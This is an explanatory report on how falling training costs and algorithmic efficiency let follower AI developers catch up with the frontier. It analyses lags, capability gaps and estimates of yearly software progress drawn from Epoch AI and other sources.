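# How Algorithmic Efficiency and Falling Costs Spread Frontier AI Capability

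## What it means for an AI capability to spread

An AI capability that starts in one company's system spreads when other companies' systems gain it or more people get access to it, usually at a lower price. These systems are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A developer builds one by adjusting billions of numerical parameters until the program predicts text well, then training it further on particular tasks. Only a few companies can afford to develop the most capable models, but other models have tended to gain the same capabilities within months or a few years.

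The spread of reasoning models is well dated. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. A reasoning model generates intermediate steps before its final answer, and so uses more computing power on each question. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) credits this technique with particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. Both models were closed, meaning that customers could send questions to them on OpenAI's servers but could not download them. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. Epoch AI, a research organisation that scores models on a common scale, puts o1-mini at 136.6 and R1 at 139.7. DeepSeek was the second developer to pass o1-mini's score, ahead of Anthropic (February 2025) and Google (March).

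R1 was far too large for a home computer. On 6 March 2025, the Chinese company Alibaba released QwQ-32B, which has about 33 billion parameters. Epoch AI includes it in a comparison of models that fit on one high-end gaming graphics card costing under $2,500. QwQ-32B scored 59% on a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 60% for o1-mini, and 76% on a broader knowledge test, compared with o1-mini's 74%. OpenAI had released o1-mini less than six months earlier. Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular tests, so the delay in real use may have been longer. OpenAI had also released the full version of o1 in December 2024, which scored 142.7, higher than R1.

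### Terms

The *frontier* is the highest capability that any publicly available model has reached by a given date. Unreleased models may be ahead of it. For instance, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Anthropic's employees had Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch.

A *lineage* is a line of models that one developer trains from its own base model and successors, without starting from another developer's parameters (weights). This excludes many models, including a smaller one that DeepSeek released with R1. That model was new and useful, but DeepSeek made it by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on R1's outputs. A *follower* is a developer that trains its own models but does not hold the frontier.

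*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Epoch AI estimates about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and about 4 × 10²⁴ for the May 2025 version of R1. R1 scores 16 points higher than GPT-4 with about a fifth of the training compute. *Inference* is running a trained model to produce output. The developer pays for training once per model, but inference costs money every time someone asks a question.

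An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. "Open source" normally means more than that. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. Someone who downloads such a model can use and modify it but doesn't learn from it how to make another.

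The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) is the common scale mentioned above. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into one number per model. The method comes from the statistics of school examinations. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D*, the capability at which a model would score 50%, and a slope *s*, which sets how sharply scores rise around that point. A model of capability *C* then has an expected score of

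1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))),

and Epoch AI fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together so that the predicted scores come as close as possible to the observed ones. This allows a comparison between two models that never took the same test, provided other models link the tests they did take.

Epoch AI fixed the index's arbitrary scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of task a model could complete, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Scores also change when Epoch AI refits the data. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in one edition and 161.7 in a later one. A more serious problem is that developers can train towards the benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-weight developers do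 this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far they are behind the frontier.

### Training, running and buying

When people say a capability has spread, they may mean that more developers can train a model that has it, that more people can run one, or that more people can buy access to one. These often happen together, as they did after o1, but they have different causes and leave different people in control.

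Buying access to a model requires only money and the seller's consent. This market is growing very fast. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, reported that its volume of paid tokens (the word fragments in which developers bill usage) rose 44-fold between early January and mid-November 2026, while spending rose only 7.6-fold (UA.News, *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*, 2026, relaying a CNBC report). All of that growth could have happened without any new company developing models. Sellers can also refuse access. Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2, a version of its top model with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, only to organisations that pass its verification programmes and to some enterprise customers (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026).

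Running a model oneself removes that dependence, because a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. But not everyone can run every open-weight model. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than eighty times as many as QwQ-32B, and needs data-centre hardware. Licences can also restrict use. Meta released Muse Spark Open in October 2026 on terms that require any company earning more than $20 million a month to sign a separate agreement (Lambert, 2026, *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*).

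Only a developer that trains its own model adds a lineage. Ten thousand firms running Kimi K3 all use the same lineage. They share whatever faults Moonshot trained into it, and to get a substantially better model they must rely on Moonshot or switch to another developer's. In mid-October, Lambert was asking where the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai had been since their summer releases. Users who wanted a newer model from either company could do little but wait. Download counts and sales figures are therefore poor evidence of how many independent actors are near the frontier. The number of organisations that can train a competitive model from scratch is a much better measure.

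### Lag, time to catch up and capability gap

There are also several ways to express how far behind a follower is. *Lag* is how long ago the frontier was where the follower's best model is now. *Time to catch up* is how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier. The *capability gap* is the difference between leader and follower on the same day, in index points or another unit of capability.

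DeepSeek's R1 gives a value for each. The time to catch up with o1-mini's September 2024 score was 130 days, which nobody could have known until DeepSeek passed it. The lag on the day of R1's release can only be estimated. R1's score fell between those of o1-mini, then 130 days old, and the full o1, then 34 days old, so the lag was between 34 and 130 days. Drawing a straight line between the two scores puts it at about 80 days. The capability gap was 3 points, from R1's 139.7 to o1's 142.7.

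Developers release models at intervals, so every measured lag involves such a choice. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts back to the first closed model that matched or exceeded the follower's score and, using a different index, gets 130 days for R1. The lag also grows while nobody releases a new model. By Raschka's count, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December.

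A follower's lag behind the frontier can shrink even if the capability gap stays the same. If the frontier rises at a steady pace, the lag equals the capability gap divided by that pace. Suppose the frontier gains 8 ECI points a year and a follower sits 6 points below it. The frontier was at the follower's level 6/8 of a year ago, so the lag is nine months. Now suppose that both speed up to 15 points a year and the follower stays 6 points below. Once the new pace has lasted a few months, the lag is 6/15 of a year, or just under five months. These rates match Epoch AI's finding that the frontier advanced by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards.

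| Frontier's gain per year | Follower's gain per year | Capability gap today | Lag | Time to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 8 points | 6 points | 9 months | 9 months |
| 15 points | 15 points | 6 points | 4.8 months | 4.8 months |
| 15 points | 12 points | 6 points | 4.8 months | 6 months |

In the last row, the follower improves more slowly than the leader. Its lag today is the same as that of the follower in the row above, so a lag measured on one day cannot distinguish the two. But this follower needs six months to reach today's frontier, and after a year its gap with the leader will have grown from 6 points to 9.

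Looking back and looking forward can give very different estimates of the lag. scaling01 put Kimi K3 between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind the American frontier in July 2026, but projected that Chinese models would not reach the level of Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after its launch. The projection is uncertain because it extends a straight trend line and depends on a score for Mythos Preview that scaling01 converted from Anthropic's own version of the index. It may already be too pessimistic about Chinese models, since in November Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, a later Anthropic model, on the index that Raschka uses.

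The right measure depends on the purpose. A government that wants to know how long it has before a dangerous capability is widely available needs a forecast of the time to catch up. The capability gap matters more to a company competing for customers now. Most published figures are lags, because researchers can calculate them from past releases alone.

### The developers in December 2026

Three American companies lead with closed models: Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2), OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra) and Google (the Gemini 4 family). Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in Raschka's comparison on 3 December. The main Chinese developers of open-weight models are Moonshot (Kimi), DeepSeek, Z.ai (GLM), Alibaba (Qwen) and MiniMax, although Alibaba sells its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, only as a closed model. The American followers include Meta, xAI, Amazon, Nvidia, Thinking Machines and Reflection, and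 the best-known European one is Mistral, in France. Meta is hard to classify because it gives away Muse Spark Open but keeps its stronger Muse Wonder closed, and Lambert judged in October that Muse Wonder was about level with the best models OpenAI and Google had then.

### The central question

In September 2024 OpenAI was the only developer with a model at o1-mini's level. By mid-August 2026, on a count from Epoch AI's table, thirteen organisations had released a model that scored higher. But only three companies advanced the frontier on the ECI between September 2024 and June 2026. OpenAI did so ten times, Google twice and Anthropic once.

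A developer can pass a two-year-old mark and still be far from the frontier, and the thirteen organisations' scores vary widely. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, it was about 5 points below the highest score to date. Mistral's best model in the table was about 20 points below, which seems a large gap for a developer still competing at the frontier.

Developers behind the frontier improve as training and inference become cheaper, techniques leak or get copied, researchers change employers, and some developers publish their weights. Most of these changes also help the leaders, especially cheaper training, because a company with a large budget can spend the savings on a better model. So it is an open question whether together they keep many independent developers near the frontier while only a few remain at it. It is also unclear whether followers would still matter once the leaders reach *transformative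 capability*, meaning AI able to change the economy or the pace of research about as much as the industrial revolution changed production. A follower five months behind today can still sell a useful product. At that point, the same delay could be minor or decisive, depending on how much the leader could do in five months.

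## Why cheaper training helps followers and leaders at once

In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program that could classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. Many more people could then afford such a program, and anyone who still had $1,000 to spend could train a better one. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) call these the access effect and the performance effect, and base their model of how capabilities spread on them.

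### How money becomes performance

The model has two steps. A developer spends *i* dollars on computing. Hardware price-performance, *f_h*, determines how many operations that money buys, and algorithmic efficiency, *f_a*, determines how much performance *p* the developer gets out of those operations:

p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Performance here means something a developer can measure directly, such as how well a language model predicts the next word. Capabilities, such as solving programming problems, depend on performance but may appear more abruptly. Computing gets cheaper and algorithms get more efficient over time, so the same money buys more performance each year.

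Epoch AI estimates that between 2023 and 2025 the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more computing performance each year after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Most of the gain came after mid-2024, when buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Buyers' gains also depended on which chips they could get. In the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia's GB300 offered about seven times as much peak performance per dollar as its H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China under American export rules.

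Algorithms improve faster than hardware, but how much faster is uncertain. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

### Two effects of one improvement

The idea behind the model appeared earlier in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), in which Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe asked whether AI that learns from less data would help small companies compete with large ones. Let *f(d)* be the performance a system reaches with an amount of data *d*, and assume that more data always improves performance. An efficiency improvement makes the system perform as if it had more data, so performance becomes *f(u(d))*, where *u(d)* is greater than *d*. Everyone who has *d* now gets a better system (the performance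 effect), and reaching the old level of performance takes less data (the access effect).

Pilz and colleagues plot performance against investment instead of data. When training gets cheaper, the curve shifts. The access effect is how far it moves left (less investment for the same performance), and the performance effect is how far it moves up (better performance for the same investment). Unless performance has hit a ceiling, the two effects occur together.

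Which developer gains more depends on the form of the improvement. Tucker and colleagues consider one kind that works like giving every developer the same amount of extra data, and another that multiplies the data each already has. Suppose a leader has 100 units of data and a follower has 10. If both receive 90 more, the leader's advantage drops from tenfold to less than twofold (190 against 100). If the improvement multiplies both by ten, the advantage stays tenfold (1,000 against 100). Effective compute is usually defined with efficiency gains as multipliers, which assumes that they leave the ratio between two developers unchanged.

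### Three developers and one capability

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the model with three groups. Large compute investors spend heavily to advance the frontier. Secondary actors spend a lot but do not try to lead. Compute-limited actors, such as academics and individuals, have little to spend. An AI model gains some "Capability X" once its performance passes a threshold.

Their example has no numbers, so the ones below are invented. The three budgets stay fixed at $1 billion, $100 million and $10 million. Each step makes training ten times as efficient, and Capability X requires 10,000 units of effective compute.

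| Step | Cost of training Capability X | Large investor's effective compute | Secondary actor's | Small actor's | Who can train it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | Nobody |
| 1 | $1 billion | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | Large investor |
| 2 | $100 million | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | Large investor and secondary actor |
| 3 | $10 million | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | All three |

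By the last step, everyone can train Capability X. But the large investor now has a hundred times the effective compute that Capability X requires, and may have discovered capabilities that the other two cannot yet train.

The example assumes that each developer's spending stays constant, that all developers receive the same efficiency improvements, and that each has only the capabilities of models it trains itself. Pilz and colleagues later relax these simplifying assumptions. The third excludes open-weight models and paid access, through which a small actor could have Capability X much sooner.

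### From a compute gap to a lag

The formula below calculates how long the follower waits. Pilz and colleagues do not calculate this, so the formula adapts their model, using growth rates in place of curves.

Suppose the leader's training compute grows *g*-fold a year, and software progress reduces the compute needed for any given capability *e*-fold a year for everyone. (Here *e* is a growth factor, not the mathematical constant.) The leader's effective compute then grows by *g* × *e* each year. A follower has 1/*R* of the leader's compute and increases it at the same pace. Its lag *L* is the time the leader took to multiply its own effective compute by *R*:

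(g × e)^L = R, and therefore L = ln R / ln(g × e).

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The table uses that growth rate and a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, so *g* is 5 and *R* is 10.

| Software progress per year (e) | Lag if the follower's compute grows as fast as the leader's | Time to reach today's frontier if the follower's compute is fixed | Share of the leader's compute that gives a 12-month lag |
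|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 10 months | 25 months | 1/15 |
| 10-fold | 7 months | 12 months | 1/50 |
| 60-fold | 5 months | 7 months | 1/300 |

From the top row to the bottom one, faster software progress cuts the follower's lag in half. But in all three cases the leader has ten times the follower's effective compute, and still will in five years. Epoch AI likewise points out that any technique that helps both sides equally leaves a tenfold compute gap unchanged.

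The formula also implies that the lag would get longer if the leader's and the follower's compute both grew more slowly. With *g* at 2.5 instead of 5 and *e* at 3, the follower in the first row would be nearly 14 months behind instead of 10, even though the ratio between the two developers would be the same. The leader would have taken more time to advance from the follower's present level to its own.

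Converting the gap into index points also requires assuming that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. The frontier has gained about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. At that pace, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is about 12 points behind if *e* has been 3 all along (a 10-month lag), and about 6 points behind if it has been 60 (a 5-month lag). If *e* instead rose from 3 to 10, the frontier would speed up to about 20 points a year and the lag would fall to 7 months, but the follower would still be 12 points behind.

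### A follower that cannot add compute

The third column of the table describes a developer that keeps training on the same amount of compute. Its models improve only through software progress, so it reaches today's frontier after ln *R* / ln *e* years, which is exactly one year when *e* is 10.

By then the leader's compute has grown fivefold, so its advantage in effective compute has risen from tenfold to fiftyfold. After another year it will be 250-fold. The follower keeps gaining capabilities that only the leader used to have, but its lag still grows, by about seven months a year if *e* is 3 and by about three months a year if *e* is 60.

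In Pilz and colleagues' example, the budget stays fixed instead, which helps the follower slightly because chips get cheaper. If a constant budget buys 49% more compute each year, the wait to reach today's frontier drops from 25, 12 and 7 months to about 18, 10 and 6. The leader's advantage still grows, but more slowly.

### How many developers are near the frontier?

The last column of the table matters when counting developers near the frontier. Suppose there are six developers: the leader and five others with a third, a tenth, a thirtieth, a hundredth and a two-hundredth of its compute. All six increase their compute at the same rate. If "near the frontier" means a lag of at most 12 months, three qualify when *e* is 3, four when it is 10, and all six when it is 60. If it means having at least a fifth of the leader's effective compute, two qualify at all three values of *e*.

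Rapid software progress can therefore put more developers within a year of the frontier without narrowing the capability gaps between them. Time and capability are both valid measures of distance from the frontier, but the claim that "many developers are near the frontier" means little unless the writer specifies which one is meant.

Among the best-funded developers, the compute gaps are much smaller than tenfold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five of them used at the end of 2025, in Nvidia H100 equivalents. OpenAI used the most, about 1.7 million, and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) the least, about 615,000, a ratio of 2.8. Even with *e* at 3, the formula gives a lag of under five months. But these totals include research and serving customers as well as training, and the companies may divide their capacity differently. OpenAI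 split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and inference.

### Performance ceilings

Everything so far assumes that more effective compute keeps producing useful gains. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and improving them further has little value. In a case like this, the leader reaches the ceiling first, the performance effect fades, and the access effect lets everyone else catch up.

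Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare a leader that increases its investment exponentially with a developer on a fixed budget, which benefits only from shared progress in hardware and algorithms. On any measure with an upper limit, such as a test score out of 100, the gap between the two eventually shrinks to zero. On a measure without a limit, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log *C*, where *C* is effective compute, provided the growth is reasonably regular. Very few useful measures grow that slowly. On a scale that rises with log *C*, as capability indices roughly do, the leader's advantage keeps growing forever.

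The gap between a leader and a follower may take years to start narrowing. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) calculates how this gap changes in training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text and can fall only to a fixed minimum. Both developers start with the same budget, but the leader increases its investment 3.57-fold a year while the follower keeps spending $1,000 on each training run. The gap in loss widens at first, because the leader's spending outruns the improvements both share, and then narrows as returns diminish. It peaks after a little over three years under the paper's preferred scaling law, and after about ten under an older one. Gundlach and colleagues also doubt that the result applies to models that learn from synthetic data or by trial and error, since those models are no longer approaching the fixed target of human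 text.

The value of a system often has no limit even when its score does. In an example from Tucker and colleagues, a system that performs a task correctly 99% of the time completes 99 tasks, on average, before its first error. At 99.9% it completes 999, so a gain of less than one percentage point lets the user leave the system alone for about ten times as long. Fogelson and colleagues make a similar point with two software engineers. One checks the AI's code every few hours and wants each piece to be right, so models from rich and poor developers will look more and more alike to her. The other wants to hand over the longest possible project, so the leader's model will keep its advantage for him.

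Performance ceilings therefore do less to close the gap between followers and leaders than the spread of near-perfect test scores suggests. Followers should catch up on routine work with a clear standard of "good enough", but much of the demand for frontier models comes from people who want to delegate longer and harder tasks.

### Thresholds and rewards for being first

Some products are worthless until their performance passes a threshold. Tucker and colleagues mention self-driving cars, which will have a mass market only once they are good enough. If an efficiency improvement takes only the leader past the threshold, the leader has a temporary monopoly. By the lag formula, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would pass the threshold roughly 5 to 10 months later if its compute grew as fast as the leader's. Faster software progress makes the next monopoly both start and end sooner.

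Dangerous capabilities can have thresholds too. If a model can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, much of the harm is already possible even if frontier models are more capable, so the access effect dominates. This effect also undermines rules that apply only to training runs above a set amount of compute. To keep covering the same capability, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall within a year to about 3 × 10²⁵ if *e* is 3, or to under 2 × 10²⁴ if *e* is 60. *The Closing Window* warns that such training could eventually move to small clusters of chips that no government monitors.

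In other markets only rank matters. An efficiency gain that multiplies everyone's effective compute doesn't change the ranking, so Tucker and colleagues conclude that it would have no effect on a pure winner-take-all market. Pilz and colleagues give algorithmic trading and litigation as examples where a marginally better model could take most of the reward. A leader can also make a temporary advantage last by building its model into products that customers find hard to leave, and then even a performance ceiling would not restore competition.

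A large company can also gain more from the same improvement simply because it has more users. A 5% increase in user engagement brings in far more money for a firm with a billion users than for one with a million. The larger firm therefore has more reason to pay for the next improvement and more revenue to do so.

### Leaders that spend more each year

The three-developer example holds budgets constant, but leaders' budgets have grown. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4. Epoch AI finds that frontier training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. It also estimates in *Our latest work* that Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

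In the lag formula, this does not lengthen the lag as long as followers expand at the same rate. If they expand more slowly, *R* and the lag both grow. The extreme case is a follower whose compute stays fixed. If a follower's compute grows threefold a year while the leader's grows fivefold, *R* rises by two thirds annually. With *e* at 10, that adds about a month and a half to the follower's lag each year. Whether followers can raise enough money to hold *R* steady depends on investors and revenue, which the model does not cover.

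### Unequal access and the role of compute

The most doubtful assumption, which Pilz and colleagues themselves question, is that everyone gets the same improvements at the same time. OpenAI, for example, published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost nothing comparable for GPT-4 in 2023. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that finding improvements also takes compute, because researchers have to test their ideas in experiments. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), some techniques save proportionally more on large training runs than on small ones, which would give the leader a higher *e* than the follower.

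In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) separated the effects of training compute, release date and developer on the scores of 809 models on a broad knowledge test. The models were released between October 2022 and March 2025. Progress shared by the whole field cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between the first and last parts of that period. Differences in efficiency between developers were often larger. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers typically did, and Microsoft got about 60 times as much. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th.

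*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4 with roughly a fifth of the training compute, and came out only a month later. If shared progress cut the compute needed sixtyfold a year, one month of it would cut compute by a factor of only 1.4. Most of the gap must therefore come from differences between the two companies or the two models.

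If a lasting difference of this kind gives the follower three times as much from each operation, its tenfold disadvantage shrinks to 3.3-fold, and with *e* at 10 the formula puts its lag at under four months instead of seven. A difference in the *rate* of improvement matters more over time. If the leader improves tenfold a year and the follower only fivefold, the gap in effective compute doubles every year and the lag keeps growing.

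The lag formula's other doubtful assumption is that compute determines performance. This is nearly true at the frontier, where Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of the top models' performance to their training compute. Across all 809 models, however, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores. The formula therefore describes competition between the largest developers better than it describes the ranking of the many smaller ones, whose data, engineering and choice of specialisation can outweigh a large difference in compute.

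Even at the frontier, a single *e* may be too simple. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, treats progress as a multiplier on compute but acknowledges that better techniques, such as training a small model on a large one's outputs, may lower the cost of existing capabilities faster than they extend the frontier. Where this happens, a follower reproducing the leader's capabilities has a higher *e* than the leader and will reach them sooner than the formula predicts.

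## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

Estimates of *e*, the factor by which software progress cuts the compute needed for a capability each year, range from about 3 to 60, partly because researchers measure two different things. *Catch-up progress* is how fast the compute needed for a capability falls after a model first reaches it. *Frontier progress* is how much software improvements contribute to capabilities that no earlier model had.

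Aaron Scher distinguishes catch-up from frontier progress in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team. Researchers can observe catch-up directly when one model reaches a level of capability and a later model reaches it with less compute. Measuring frontier progress requires comparisons with training runs nobody did, such as training a program from 2012 with today's compute, so researchers have to extrapolate.

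Catch-up is probably faster. A follower knows that the capability is achievable, often knows roughly how the leader achieved it, and may be able to train on the leader's outputs, a technique called distillation. But as Anson Ho explains in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI's newsletter, a developer whose largest model was trained with 10²⁵ FLOP cannot use distillation to surpass that model with the same amount of compute.

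The catch-up rate matters most to followers because it determines how long they need to reach today's frontier. The frontier rate helps determine how far the leader has moved by then. In the earlier example, the follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and cannot add more. It reaches today's frontier in about nine months if catch-up progress is 20-fold a year. If frontier progress is only threefold a year and the leader's compute grows fivefold a year, the leader will by then have eight times its present effective compute.

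### Following the least compute that reaches a fixed level

The simplest way to measure catch-up progress is to fix a capability level, find the first model to reach it, and then find each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. Fitting a straight line to the logarithm of these models' training compute against their release dates gives the yearly rate at which the required compute falls.

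Two Alibaba models are enough to calculate a rate of decline. By Scher's estimate, Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, took about 7.8 × 10²³ and scored higher. That is an elevenfold reduction, equivalent to nearly 50-fold a year.

Scher applied the method to models from March 2023 to September 2025. He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten benchmarks, and drew a line for every fifth point on the index. The twelve lines gave yearly reductions from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, with a median of 16-fold. An average that gave more weight to the levels Scher trusted most was 57-fold, rounded to "60×" in his title. At the median and weighted average rates, the compute needed for a capability halves every two to three months.

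*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes a similar analysis using the scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Across ten overlapping capability ranges, the estimated reductions in required compute run from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. Its authors put this analysis in an appendix because they considered it less reliable than their main method. Scher disagreed, noting that it draws on more models.

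### Fitting a model of compute, date and performance

The alternative is to write down how performance should depend on compute and date, and fit that equation to many models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from a standard scaling law. It gives a model's loss *L* (its error in predicting text) in terms of its number of parameters *N* and the amount of training data *D*:

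L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

Here *E* is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data. To add software progress, they replaced *N* and *D* with effective quantities that grow with the year *Y*:

N_eff = N × exp(α′(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × exp(β′(Y − Y₀)).

A model with *N* parameters built in year *Y* performs like a model with *N_eff* parameters built in the reference year *Y₀*, and the same applies to data. The constants α′ and β′ set the pace of progress. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates for effective parameters and effective data. If parameters and data each became twice as effective every 16.8 months, effective compute would double every 8.4 months.

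Ho and colleagues studied 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. This is a 2.7-fold fall each year, which most later writers round to 3. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time, 4.5 to 14.3 months, corresponds to yearly factors of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives this range, rounded to 2 to 6. A later calculation with updated data produced the same central figure but widened the interval for the yearly factor to between 1.5 and 64.

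The estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not later training, including the kind that produces reasoning models. It is also partly historical, since some of the models it is based on predate the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses overall capability in place of loss. Its equation is

C = k log F + b,

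where *C* is capability, *F* is training compute, *k* is how much capability rises with compute, and *b* is the quality of the software. The two influences are hard to separate because developers usually improve their software and add compute at the same time. To isolate *k*, the authors compared models within a single generation of Meta's Llama family, which share the same algorithms and data but differ in compute. Three generations of four models each gave an average *k* of 0.168.

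Software quality among frontier models rose by 0.297 a year. A developer would need about six times as much compute (exp(0.297 / 0.168)) to get the same gain from compute alone. The central estimate is therefore that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

The estimate depends heavily on *k*, and the choice of method can change it more than sevenfold without any new models or benchmarks. The *k* from Llama 2 gives fourfold, and the lower *k* from Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold, because software must account for more of the improvement when compute accounts for less. The confidence intervals for the three generations together run from 1 to 50. Estimating *k* from all the models instead of the Llama families gives 2.7-fold, and a regression on compute and date together gives 20-fold.

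In all of these equations, software progress is the part of the improvement that compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth left over after counting labour and capital. Errors in the compute figures therefore cause errors in the estimate of software progress.

### Two models with similar compute

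The Epoch AI essay includes a rough check that needs only a few models. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 and released gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, in August 2025. The two used about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scored much higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

Compute cannot explain the gap in MMLU scores between GPT-3 and the newer model, but the gap can be converted into an equivalent amount of compute. Other GPT models, excluding reasoning models, show how MMLU scores rise with pre-training compute, which indicates how much extra compute GPT-3 would have needed to match the newer model. This works out to a 2-fold to 5-fold saving for each year between the two models, which compounds to between about 30-fold and 3,000-fold over five years.

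This estimate may be too low because later GPT models also had better software, so the curve probably overstates what compute alone would have done for GPT-3. It could also be too high because gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model, and training compute excludes the extra compute it uses when answering. The example makes a rate near 1 hard to believe, but it covers only one test.

### Comparing the estimates

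| Source | What it covers | Yearly reduction in compute | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 231 models, 2012–2023, pre-training only | About 3-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%), later widened to 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Models up to 2025, mostly pre-training | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI, calculated | Models from 2023–2025, with some post-training gains | 16-fold or 57-fold | 2 to 30,000 across capability levels |
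| MIRI, Scher's overall judgement | Catch-up in recent years and the year ahead | 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80%) |
| Epoch AI essay | Ho's judgement, including post-training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |

The essay also lists a 2025 estimate of threefold a year, with an interval from twofold to 40-fold, which Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker got by fitting a statistical model.

Mertens and colleagues provide evidence that part of the spread in the table is real. Their 7.5-fold figure for progress shared by the whole field is about 3.5-fold a year, measured between the midpoints of the first and last parts of their sample. But the least compute any major developer used to reach a low score on their knowledge test fell 50-fold, or nearly 8,000-fold if small developers are included. Even spread over the full 26 months from January 2023 to March 2025, these declines are about 6-fold and 60-fold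 a year.

Both sets of figures come from the same 809 models. The shared rate describes the average developer, while the least-compute method picks out the most efficient developer and its most efficient model. A government worried about who could train a dangerous model cares about the most efficient developer, but a typical follower should not expect to match that developer's efficiency.

### The dispute over MIRI's figures

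Each of Scher's lines is based on between two and eight models. The steepest, at 45 points on the index, starts with xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with much less compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. Algorithms did not improve that much in a week. GPT-5 and Grok 4, released a month apart, present a similar problem. Extrapolating the fivefold difference in their compute would give a 244-million-fold change per year.

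One critic argued that Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model accounted for Scher's result, since both were widely seen as using a lot of compute to make up for inefficient software. When Scher removed them, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell only from 57 to 44. Capability levels that involved neither model still showed declines of 16-fold to 26-fold a year. The critic accepted that the claim was wrong, but still thought the weighted average had fallen a lot for such a small change in the data.

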